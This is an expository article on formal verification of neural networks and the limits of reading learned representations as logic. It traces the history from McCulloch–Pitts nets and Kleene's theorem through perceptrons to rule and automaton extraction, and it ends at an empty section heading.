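# Formal verification of neural networks and the limits of logical analysis of learned representations

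## Networks, specifications and proofs

Formal verification of neural networks means proving mathematically that a trained network never gives certain outputs on a stated set of inputs. The methods come from program verification, which is nearly as old as the electronic computer. As Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short program computes factorials. He proved a lemma for each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof for the whole program.

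Turing could prove his factorial program correct because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for a picture of a cat or a correct translation from English into Hindi, which is why people train networks on these tasks. Nobody can therefore prove that a classifier is right about cats. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness doesn't change the label, or that a robot's controller never steers towards an obstacle. How much safety such proofs can provide, and whether understanding the network's internal workings could provide more, are open questions.

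### What a trained network computes

A network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The commonest choice in verified networks is the ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it replaces negative sums by 0 and leaves the others as they are. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In the notation of the survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

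zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. The output layer often omits σ. Since weighted sums are linear and a ReLU has two linear pieces, a ReLU network as a whole is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is an ordinary linear formula.

A designer picks the number of layers and units. A training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, then adjusts the weights in many small steps to fit the outputs to a set of examples, so nobody chose any particular weight's value for a reason.

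Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks side by side that make the consequence visible. Both have two inputs, three hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. One of them computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, so a reader can see why the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂. The other network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig says only that its function is less clear. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), which looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum. But for (−5, −5) all three hidden units give 0, so the network returns its final bias, 0.07, instead of the maximum, −5. Bollig does not claim that training produced these weights, but trained weights do look like them, and a real network may have millions.

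### The verification problem

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. It has two parts, which verification researchers call the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition picks out a set X of inputs and the postcondition a set Y of allowed outputs. Everything outside Y is forbidden. The verification problem, for a network f, is to decide whether

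x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y,

or, put the other way round, whether any input in X leads to a forbidden output. An input that does so is a counterexample. Tools mostly work with the negative form. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a specification file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the property holds if no input fits the description, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

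The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. One of Albarghouthi's examples starts from a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel a number between 0 and 1. X contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, and Y contains the outputs that give the original label the highest score. X is a 784-dimensional box containing infinitely many images.

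Other specifications need no reference input. Albarghouthi cites one for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by recommending the action with the lowest score. If the intruding aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and far slower than one's own, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. Such global properties give stronger assurance than local ones, but they are hard to write for images or text because, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, individual input values, such as those of pixels, have no clear meaning.

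A proof covers only what the specification states. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Albarghouthi is among the verification researchers who think that finding the right specification is harder than verifying that a network satisfies it.

A network with one input and two hidden units is large enough to show the main methods at work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2 and the specification y ≤ 1.5.

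Here X is the interval from 0 to 2, and the forbidden outputs are all numbers above 1.5. The question is whether any x in X makes y greater than 1.5. The weights are hand-picked to make the arithmetic easy to do on paper. At x = 2 the output is 2 − 1 = 1, which the specification allows, but this checks only one of infinitely many inputs. To cover the rest, exact solvers split the problem into cases, while bounding methods compute a range that contains every value y could take.

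### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or to find an input that violates it. It returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether the property holds for every query it accepts.

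Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, but completeness can require a great deal of computation. Some algorithms always correctly decide whether a ReLU network is robust, but Singh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete in general. In practice, every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete. They replace the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler set that encloses it, called a relaxation. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, neither does the exact one, and the proof is sound. If the larger set does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the forbidden output may lie in the part that the relaxation added.

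A reported violation is also easier for others to check than a "holds" verdict, because anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample, while a claim that none exists comes with no such witness. The scoring of VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce the counterexample. A false "holds" can therefore go unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

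When a sound verifier returns "holds", the result is a worst-case guarantee: it applies to every input in X, including inputs that nobody has seen and inputs that an attacker might construct. Testing cannot give this for a continuous set, however many samples the tester takes. Suppose a million test values between 0 and 2 have all produced acceptable outputs on some network. There are gaps between neighbouring test values, and three extra ReLU units are enough to put a spike into one of them:

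k · (ReLU(x − a) − 2 · ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)).

This expression is zero except between a and a + 2w, where it climbs to a height of k · w and comes down again. A small w makes the spike fit the gap, and a large k makes it as tall as one likes. The network with the spike agrees with the original on all million tests and violates any upper limit on the output. So the test results alone cannot show which of the two networks the tester has. A tester who also knew how fast the output can change between test values could close the gaps, but that knowledge would have to come from an analysis of the weights, which is verification again. (A test can of course refute a property. One bad output is enough.)

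Testing on samples can support a claim about the average failure rate. Ten thousand independent draws from a fixed distribution, without one failure, justify 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3 in 10,000. That assurance is useful for many products, but it gives little protection against someone who searches for failures, and it no longer holds once the inputs in use stop following the sampled distribution. Some verification tools now offer statistical guarantees of this kind alongside proofs. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team behind the tool NNV describes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives error rates from samples. The method scales better to large networks than the tool's exact and enclosing methods,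 but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

Even a sound proof may not apply to the network as it runs, because most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the computer rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove the property as written while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both answers could count as correct. For 2026 the organisers required that the input satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that returned "holds". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and concede that the verdict on counterexamples very close to the boundary still depends on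 how the software does its arithmetic. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the specification language in which a query can state whether it concerns real or rounded numbers, which the old version left open.

### Proving, translating, interpreting

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three tasks: proving an input-output property (as described so far), rewriting the network as a logical formula, and explaining what its internal activations mean. Success at one does not bring success at the others.

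Rewriting a ReLU network as logic is easy, if the aim is exactness. For the small network above, with h₁ and h₂ for the two hidden activations, the query becomes:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 2
- (x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0) or (x > 0 and h₁ = x)
- (x − 1 ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0) or (x − 1 > 0 and h₂ = x − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂ and y > 1.5

A counterexample is a choice of x, h₁, h₂ and y that makes all four lines true. Bollig proves that the same method works for every ReLU network and that an algorithm can always decide the resulting formula. Albarghouthi shows that the formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of units and connections. The translation is exact, but it does not explain the network. A million opaque weights in the network become a million coefficients in the formula, and a reader who could not follow Bollig's second network will not be able to follow its formula.

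Interpretation requires a different kind of claim, such as that one activation tracks the presence of a wheel or another tracks the tone of a sentence. Such a claim links a number inside the network to a concept outside it. In an ordinary program, the programmer makes this link by naming a variable "speed" and using it accordingly. Singh and colleagues stress that the units of a trained network have no such meaning attached. A single activation may well respond to several unrelated things at once, a difficulty that research on superposition has made much sharper.

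The language of Roy and colleagues allows queries about hidden layers, so a verifier can in principle prove that whenever a certain activation exceeds 3, the output stays below 1. But the proof would not show whether that activation represents a wheel.

Singh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a network may satisfy its specification and still not deserve trust. They report on ProFIt, which breaks a robustness proof into parts, one per unit, and displays the image features on which the important parts depend. For networks with standard training, the proofs depended on spurious features that made no sense to a human viewer. Training with a verifier, which makes networks easier to prove robust, removed the spurious features but also some of the meaningful ones. These results are a good reason not to treat a proof as evidence that a network understands its inputs. The proof still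 holds for every input in X, whichever features it depends on. The spurious features are a concern for inputs outside X, which the proof does not cover.

Logicians and interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for different things. A logic circuit is an arrangement of gates that computes a function of binary inputs, and each gate has a fixed meaning by definition. Albarghouthi's example is the formula (p and q) or not r, which uses one AND gate, one OR gate and one NOT gate. Its three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a table with eight rows describes the function completely.

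A model circuit is the subset of a trained network's parts that is said to produce a particular behaviour. Its parts carry continuous activations instead of truth values, and nobody defined what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks from their internals, search for such subsets. Each proposed circuit is a hypothesis about the full network, and researchers need evidence of its faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces what the full network does. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the usual search methods rely on heuristics or approximations and offer no provable guarantee over a continuous range of inputs. The paper uses verifiers to prove, for several vision models, that a model circuit agrees with the full network throughout a stated region of inputs. These proofs do not establish what the circuit's parts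 mean.

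## Neurons as logic gates (1943 to 1969)

Neural networks and logic circuits were once the same subject. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) proposed a theory of the nervous system in which every neuron acts as a logic gate. Warren McCulloch was a psychiatrist who studied the brain, and Walter Pitts was a logician of about twenty. They set out to calculate what a given net of neurons will do and to find a net that behaves in a prescribed way, and they solved both problems for nets without loops.

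### The assumptions

The theory rests on five assumptions about neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire. There is nothing in between.
2. A fixed number of synapses must be active within a short period to make a neuron fire. Neither the neuron's earlier activity nor the position of the synapses changes that number.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
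4. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The structure of the net never changes.

The logician Stephen Kleene stated the resulting rule compactly in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951). Time runs in equal steps, and a neuron with threshold h fires at time t exactly when at least h of the excitatory endings on it, and none of the inhibitory ones, belong to neurons that fired at t − 1. Such a neuron is a threshold unit, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A large enough negative weight has the same effect as an inhibitory ending.

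McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons are more complicated than their model, and they proved that several of its idealisations don't change which behaviours nets can produce. For example, if inhibition raises a neuron's threshold instead of blocking it, nets can still produce all the same behaviours, though perhaps with a different net and a different delay.

### From net to formula and back

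Write N(t) for the statement "neuron N fires at time t". Suppose a neuron has threshold 2, three excitatory inputs a, b and c, and one inhibitory input d. It fires at time t exactly when, at t − 1,

[(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)] and not d.

The general rule in McCulloch and Pitts has the same form. It lists every set of excitatory inputs large enough to fire the neuron, joins the members of each set with AND, joins the sets with OR, and adds the condition that no inhibitory input is active. If a is itself an inner neuron, one replaces it with its own formula, which concerns time t − 2. In a net without loops, these replacements end at the input neurons and leave a formula about which inputs fired and which did not at particular earlier times.

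The converse also holds. Four small nets compute "p one step ago", "p or q", "p and q" and "p and not q", each with some delay, and connecting them gives a net for any formula made from these operations. The one restriction is that the formula must be false when none of its inputs fire, because a neuron in this theory cannot start firing without input. A net can therefore compute "p and not q" but not "not q" alone.

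Kleene restated the result by counting possible input histories. With k input neurons and a window of l time steps, each history is a k × l table of zeros and ones, so there are 2^(kl) possible histories, or 64 for two inputs and three steps. An event is any set of these tables. For every event that excludes the all-zero table, there is a net with a neuron that fires two steps later if and only if the event occurred. In this net, a separate neuron detects each table in the set, and a final neuron takes the OR of their outputs.

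### A net for an illusion

The worked example in McCulloch and Pitts is a sensory illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat, but if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. Let H be the receptor for heat and C the receptor for cold. The requirements for the two sensations are

- heat(t) = H(t − 1) or [C(t − 3) and not C(t − 2)]
- cold(t) = C(t − 2) and C(t − 1).

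The construction starts from the innermost brackets. A relay neuron a repeats the signal from the cold receptor C one step later, so a(t) = C(t − 1). The cold neuron fires only if both a and C fired one step earlier, which gives the required condition, C(t − 2) and C(t − 1). Neuron a also excites another neuron, b, which C inhibits, so b(t) = C(t − 2) and not C(t − 1). The heat neuron fires if either H or b fired one step earlier.

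A brief touch, with the receptor C active at step 1 only, runs through the net like this:

| Step | C | a | b | Heat | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If C fires at steps 1 and 2, the cold neuron fires at step 3 and b stays silent, since C inhibits it. So far the net reproduces the illusion. But if the object is gone at step 3, the relay a still fires at that step while C is silent, so b fires at step 4 and the heat neuron fires at step 5. By these formulas, every exposure to cold ends in a brief sensation of heat, however long it lasted, but according to the verbal description, a long exposure should produce only cold. Requiring that C was also silent at t − 4 would fix this. The net matches the formula exactly, but the formula differs from the description, at least on a literal reading.

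### Loops and Kleene's theorem

The method of replacement fails when a neuron's output returns to it, directly or through other neurons. Kleene gives the simplest case, a neuron M with threshold 1 that receives excitation from an input N and from itself. Its rule is M(t) = N(t − 1) or M(t − 1). Replacing M(t − 1) by its own formula gives N(t − 1) or N(t − 2) or M(t − 2), which still contains M, so the replacement never ends. If M starts silent, it begins firing one step after N first fires and never stops, so it records whether N has ever fired, which no formula about a fixed window of time can express.

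The starting state also matters, because if the past were infinite, M could have been firing forever without any input from N. Kleene therefore gave every net a first moment and a fixed initial state. McCulloch and Pitts had offered theorems on nets with loops, but Kleene found that part of their paper obscure and worked out his own treatment in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a version of which was published in 1956.

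Kleene proved that nets with loops can detect all regular events and no others, and that the same limit applies to every digital machine with finitely many states. An event is a class of input histories, and it is regular if one can build it from finitely many short stretches of input by three operations: allowing alternatives, putting one stretch after another, and repeating a stretch any number of times. "N has fired at least once" is regular, and so is "N has fired an even number of times", because one can repeat a pair of firings any number of times, with any amount of silence between firings.

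The limit comes from memory. A net of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, since each neuron is either firing or silent. Suppose a net must detect whether input A has fired exactly as often as input B. If A fires alone, anywhere from zero to 2ⁿ times, there are 2ⁿ + 1 possible histories, so at least two of them must leave the net in the same state. If B then fires as often as A did in one of those two, the net gives the same answer for both, even though the counts match in only one. Adding neurons can let a net handle longer histories, but every finite net fails on some history.

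McCulloch and Pitts had remarked that a net with an external tape can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and that without the tape it can compute only part of this. Kleene's theorem identified which part. The theorem also influenced work outside brain modeling. Rabin and Scott, in their work on finite automata, list nerve nets among the first definitions of such machines and name Kleene's theorem as a particular influence. For the analysis of networks, the theorem is valuable because it shows that a net of on-off units can be described exactly even if it has loops, though the description may be enormous.

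### Gates from threshold units

Later threshold units dropped the ban on firing unprompted, which makes all three basic gates available as single units:

| Gate | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 2 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 1 |
| NOT | −1 | 0 |

An input of 0 gives the NOT unit a sum of 0, which reaches the threshold, and an input of 1 gives it a sum of −1, which does not.

XOR, "one or the other but not both", needs more than one unit. Suppose a single unit with weights v and w and threshold θ computed it. With both inputs off, the unit must not fire, so θ is above 0. With either input on alone, it must fire, so v ≥ θ and w ≥ θ. Adding these gives v + w ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ, so whatever the weights, the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong for XOR.

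Three threshold units can compute exclusive or (XOR). One computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit has threshold 1, with weight 1 from the OR unit and weight −1 from the AND unit. The output unit receives 1 − 0 and fires when one input is on, but receives 1 − 1 and stays silent when both are on. Any Boolean function can be written using AND, OR and NOT, so layers of threshold units can compute every Boolean function. Researchers knew this from the start.

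### An exact formula can be unreadable

Kleene had already noticed that the standard formula for an event, its complete form, can be longer than necessary. One of his examples can be described with three elementary statements about one neuron, but its complete form has 40 conjunctions, one for each qualifying table of six entries. Using the complete form simplified his proof but made the resulting net more complicated.

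That waste was avoidable, because a shorter OR of ANDs existed. For some threshold units no shorter one exists. Take a unit with 21 inputs, all with weight 1, and threshold 11. It fires when a majority of its inputs are on. The McCulloch–Pitts rule writes it as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for every set of 11 inputs, and the number of such sets is

21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716.

No shorter list of ANDs works. For any input pattern with exactly 11 inputs on, some AND in the formula must be true. If that AND required fewer than 11 inputs to be on, it would stay true after every other input was switched off, even though the majority was gone. So it must require all 11, and no other pattern with exactly 11 inputs on can satisfy it. Each of the 352,716 patterns therefore needs its own AND. The same argument gives three ANDs for three inputs and ten for five, so the number grows quickly as inputs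 are added.

The formula is exact and a computer can check it, but a person given it without explanation would struggle to discover that it means "at least 11 of 21". Much of this difficulty comes from the notation. A decision diagram, which reads the inputs one at a time and branches on each, needs only 121 decision points for the same function, because it only has to track how many inputs so far were on and how many were off. Complexity theorists later studied circuits with threshold gates as separate classes, because these gates compute so much in one step.

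Better notation helps less when the weights are unequal. With equal weights, the unit can be summarized as "at least 11 of 21" because only the count matters. If training has given the 21 inputs 21 different weights, it matters which inputs are on, and there may be no way to summarize the unit in words. The formula might be shorter than the one for equal weights, whose 352,716 terms are the most that 21 positively weighted inputs can require. One dominant weight could reduce it to a single input. Without such a simplification, the most compact exact description of the unit may be its 21 weights and its threshold, which are the numbers the formula was supposed to explain.

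### Doubts in the founding texts

McCulloch and Pitts had strong reservations about their own logical account of neurons. They proved that a fixed net with loops can reproduce the behaviour of a net that learns, but wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought of learning as an enduring physical change, and of short-term changes in a neuron's responsiveness as the effect of continuous variables such as ionic concentrations. Their theorem doesn't show which wiring a learning process will actually produce, and someone analysing a trained network has to deal with that wiring.

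McCulloch and Pitts also observed that a net's behaviour does not determine its wiring, because indefinitely many differently wired nets can realise the same formula. Even a complete record of what a net does would therefore not reveal its internal mechanism. A net's present state also does not determine its past, because when an OR unit fires, either input could have caused it.

McCulloch and Pitts made bolder claims about meaning. They held that the smallest unit of mental life is the activity of a single neuron, that this activity is "inherently propositional", and that a full specification of the net would give psychology everything it could hope for. Their own example gives these claims little support. The neuron for heat signifies heat because they assigned it that role and attached one input to a heat receptor. Someone who had only the wiring diagram could derive exactly when the neuron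 fires, but not that the firing has anything to do with temperature.

John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, took up the subject in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* reproduces the lecture's complaint about formal logic as a tool. Von Neumann granted that logic has many good sides, but he said it is technically among the most stubborn parts of mathematics because it works with "rigid, all-or-none concepts" and has very little contact with continuous ones.

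Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. In a threshold unit, such a change almost always has no effect, but occasionally it makes the output jump. The method therefore needs units whose output varies continuously. Such units predate the logical calculus. In 1941 Alston Householder, a member of the same circle of mathematical biologists in Chicago, published a model whose units would today count as ReLUs, and some of Pitts's early papers developed it further.

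Kleene raised a related doubt about the body, using breathing as his example. People can control their breathing deliberately, through nerves that he treated as digital, but it usually depends on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which is a continuous quantity. Kleene conceded that digital parts could approximate this control, but he thought the continuous version might remain "the simplest and most efficient". He thus distinguished whether a logical description exists from whether it is a good one.

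Another of Kleene's reservations bears more directly on interpretation. His theory represents an event by the firing of one neuron and assumes that neurons never malfunction. He thought it biologically implausible that an organism would ever store important information this way, and proposed running many copies of a circuit in parallel so that a few faults would do no harm. Each copy would still have a clear meaning. In a distributed representation, where each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts, there may be no such copy to find.

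### Perceptrons

McCulloch and Pitts's nets had to be designed, but in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced a machine that could find its own weights, the perceptron. The simplified form that critics later analysed has three parts: a grid of on-off pixels, a layer of units that each compute a fixed function of the pixels, and one threshold unit that adds up their outputs with adjustable weights. When the machine classifies a training example wrongly, the learning rule adjusts the weights towards the right answer. Around 1960 Rosenblatt and colleagues proved that this process reaches a correct set of weights after finitely many rounds of training, if one exists.

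Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, examined this proviso in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They measured a task's difficulty by its order. A perceptron's order is the largest number of pixels that any one of its middle units depends on, and a task's order is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. A machine can solve a low-order task by adding up local evidence.

Parity, the task of telling whether the number of active pixels is odd, has the highest possible order. For an image of n pixels, at least one middle unit must depend on all n.

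1. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. By rewriting its middle units, one can assume that each simply checks whether all the pixels in some set of at most k are on.
2. Rearranging the pixels does not change parity. So one can average the weights over all rearrangements, and the averaged perceptron still gives correct answers. Its weights now depend only on the size of each set.
3. If m pixels are on, the number of sets of size j that are entirely on is m! / (j! (m − j)!), which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The output unit's total is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
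4. As m runs through 0, 1, 2, up to n, parity alternates, so the total must pass back and forth across the threshold n times. A polynomial needs degree at least n to do that. Hence k is at least n.

Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, which is whether the active pixels form a single joined-up figure. Its order grows without limit as the image gets larger. One proof, due to David Huffman, encodes parity problems in figures, so that a machine able to detect connectedness could also compute parity. Perceptrons of bounded order can compute only those topological properties of an image that depend on the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

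These theorems apply to machines with one adjustable layer on top of units that each receive only a limited part of the image. They do not show that neural networks in general cannot compute parity. If every middle unit can receive all n pixels, n middle units are enough. The first fires when at least one pixel is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with alternating weights of 1 and −1, starting with 1, and fires when the total is at least 1. The total is 1 when the number of "on" pixels is odd and 0 when it is even. With two pixels, this is the XOR net described above. A net with a loop can also compute parity if it receives the pixels one at a time, because it only has to store whether the count so far is odd. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a net exists.

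Critics at the time thought the results depended too much on the restriction. In his review of the book, H. D. Block objected that Minsky and Papert had studied "a severely limited class of machines" from a viewpoint foreign to Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with no limit on its middle units can solve any classification problem. Minsky and Papert could reply that a middle unit wired to every pixel gives up the local, parallel computation that made perceptrons attractive, and the theorem on parity supports them on this point. They had less evidence for their opinion of deeper machines. In 1971 they wrote that virtually nothing was known about networks whose middle units are themselves perceptrons, but that they believed such networks could do little more than a perceptron of low order. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, who trained networks with several layers,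 called that pessimism misplaced.

Many people blame *Perceptrons* for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert instead blamed the lack of a learning rule better than Rosenblatt's at assigning credit for a result. The book showed that mathematicians can prove limits on a whole class of learning machines, whatever weights training produces. Because its proofs did not depend on the weights, they could not explain how any particular trained machine worked.

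### Which assumptions survived learned weights

The idea that a network is a formula comes from the logical tradition, and it still holds when the weights are learned. A threshold unit with weights of 0.33 and 1.13 still computes some Boolean function of on-off inputs, and a ReLU network also has an exact formula. But there is no guarantee that a trained network's formula will be short or follow a plan, as there was for the nets of McCulloch and Pitts, which people designed from formulas.

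The idea that analyzing a network is deduction is also still valid, because a proof about a network holds regardless of how its weights were set, though finding a proof can require too much computation.

The assumption that a unit is a proposition fits trained networks much less well. A trained threshold unit is still on or off, but there may be no simpler way to describe when it turns on than to give its weights. A ReLU with activation 0.7 is neither true nor false. The statement that its weighted sum is positive is true or false, but it describes a sum inside the network, not something outside it, such as heat or cold.

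## Rules and Boolean circuits from trained networks (1986 to 2026)

In the nets of McCulloch and Pitts, one neuron stands for one statement. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described a different scheme, distributed representation, in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In this scheme, a concept is a pattern of activity, and the patterns for different concepts share units.

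Suppose a network has four on-off units and each animal switches on exactly two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the four units can represent six animals, while a code with one unit per animal would need six units. If "dog" switches on units 1 and 2, "trout" units 1 and 3, and "beetle" units 1 and 4, then unit 1 has an exact logical description, "dog or trout or beetle", but that isn't a concept anyone uses.

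The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that symbolic rules describe such networks only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. That same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. They pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". A symbol system accounts for this because both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. A network, they argued, either lacks such structure and leaves the ability unexplained, or has it and is merely one way of building a symbol system.

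Their dispute was about the human mind, but it also matters for trained networks. If a network implements rules, an analyst can hope to recover them exactly, but if Smolensky was right, the recovered rules will fit most cases and fail on the rest.

### M-of-N rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) started with a network whose units already had meanings. They built it from rules in biology textbooks and papers, with a unit for each term and strong links for each rule's conditions. They added weak links so that training could bring in new conditions, trained the network on examples, and then turned it back into rules.

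The last step assumes that, after training, every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training has not changed what any unit means. Under the first assumption, each unit is a threshold unit, so one could list every set of inputs that switches it on. These lists grow very rapidly, as the McCulloch–Pitts formula does. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the listed rules were parts of a simpler rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", and designed a method that finds such rules directly.

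It has six steps. Towell and Shavlik illustrate it in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9.

1. Group the links with similar weights. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.
2. Replace each weight by its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. With one large link active, the four small ones can raise the total to at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too little. Two large links give 12.2, which is enough without help. The small links can go.
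4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on. Unit Z needs no correction.
5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are on) exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least 2 of A, C and F".

This rule agrees with the original unit on all 128 input patterns, but most extracted rules are not guaranteed to match their units. Step 3 also removes any group that no training example needs, even though other inputs may need it. Towell and Shavlik concede that only an exact copy of a unit and its links would rule out differences between rules and network. Most errors come from weak links that are negligible individually but add up, roughly as one would expect from Smolensky's view.

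Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems about DNA. One network had to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, from 57 positions in the DNA. It had 228 input units and learned from 106 examples. The other had to find splice junctions, the boundaries at which cells cut out unneeded DNA, and 1,000 examples were used for it. The textbook rules alone classified 50 per cent of the promoter examples and 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples correctly. On examples held back from training, the extracted rules did about as well as the networks they came from, with no statistically significant difference on either problem. Nine rules replaced a promoter network of about 3,000 links, while the older method of listing sufficient sets produced 322 rules.

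On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99 per cent of the time for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. But where the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it in only 10 and 31 per cent of cases, respectively. Towell and Shavlik could count this as a success, since they wanted better biology and the rules left out some of the network's overfitting. For a safety analysis it is a serious weakness, because someone who read the rules to find where the network fails would miss most of its known failures.

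The method also depends heavily on how the network is initialized. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings of units are usually quite stable during training, but they warn that if the initial rules lack a necessary term, training will change the meanings of existing units to compensate. Networks that start from random weights, as nearly all do today, violate the method's assumptions because their units have no assigned meanings for training to preserve.

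### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. By Kleene's theorem, a net of on-off units can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. But the state of a trained recurrent network is a list of real numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite automaton matches the network.

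Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher for L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton using two kinds of query, which test whether a particular word belongs to the language and whether the current automaton is correct. Classifying the word with the network answers the first kind. Checking a whole automaton against the network is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the check.

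They divided the network's state space into regions and treated each region as one state to get a second, cruder automaton. They then ran the network on any word that the two automata classified differently. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they gave the word to L* as a counterexample. If the cruder automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stopped when the two automata agreed on every word. Every counterexample is genuine, but both automata may differ from the network in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that either one matches the network.

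The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random regular languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. An older technique, which divides every dimension of the state space into equal intervals, did not finish within 1,000 seconds on comparable networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

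No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets, since that takes unlimited counting. One network trained on this task had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly. As L* extracted automata from the network, each counterexample added one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight. The search for counterexamples then found a word with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted.

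The method failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. After 178 seconds L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose answers on the training words were barely better than chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The failed extraction still refuted the claim that the network had learned the rule for email addresses, because within seconds it found that the network accepted "25.net", which contains no @ sign.

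### Compiling networks into decision diagrams

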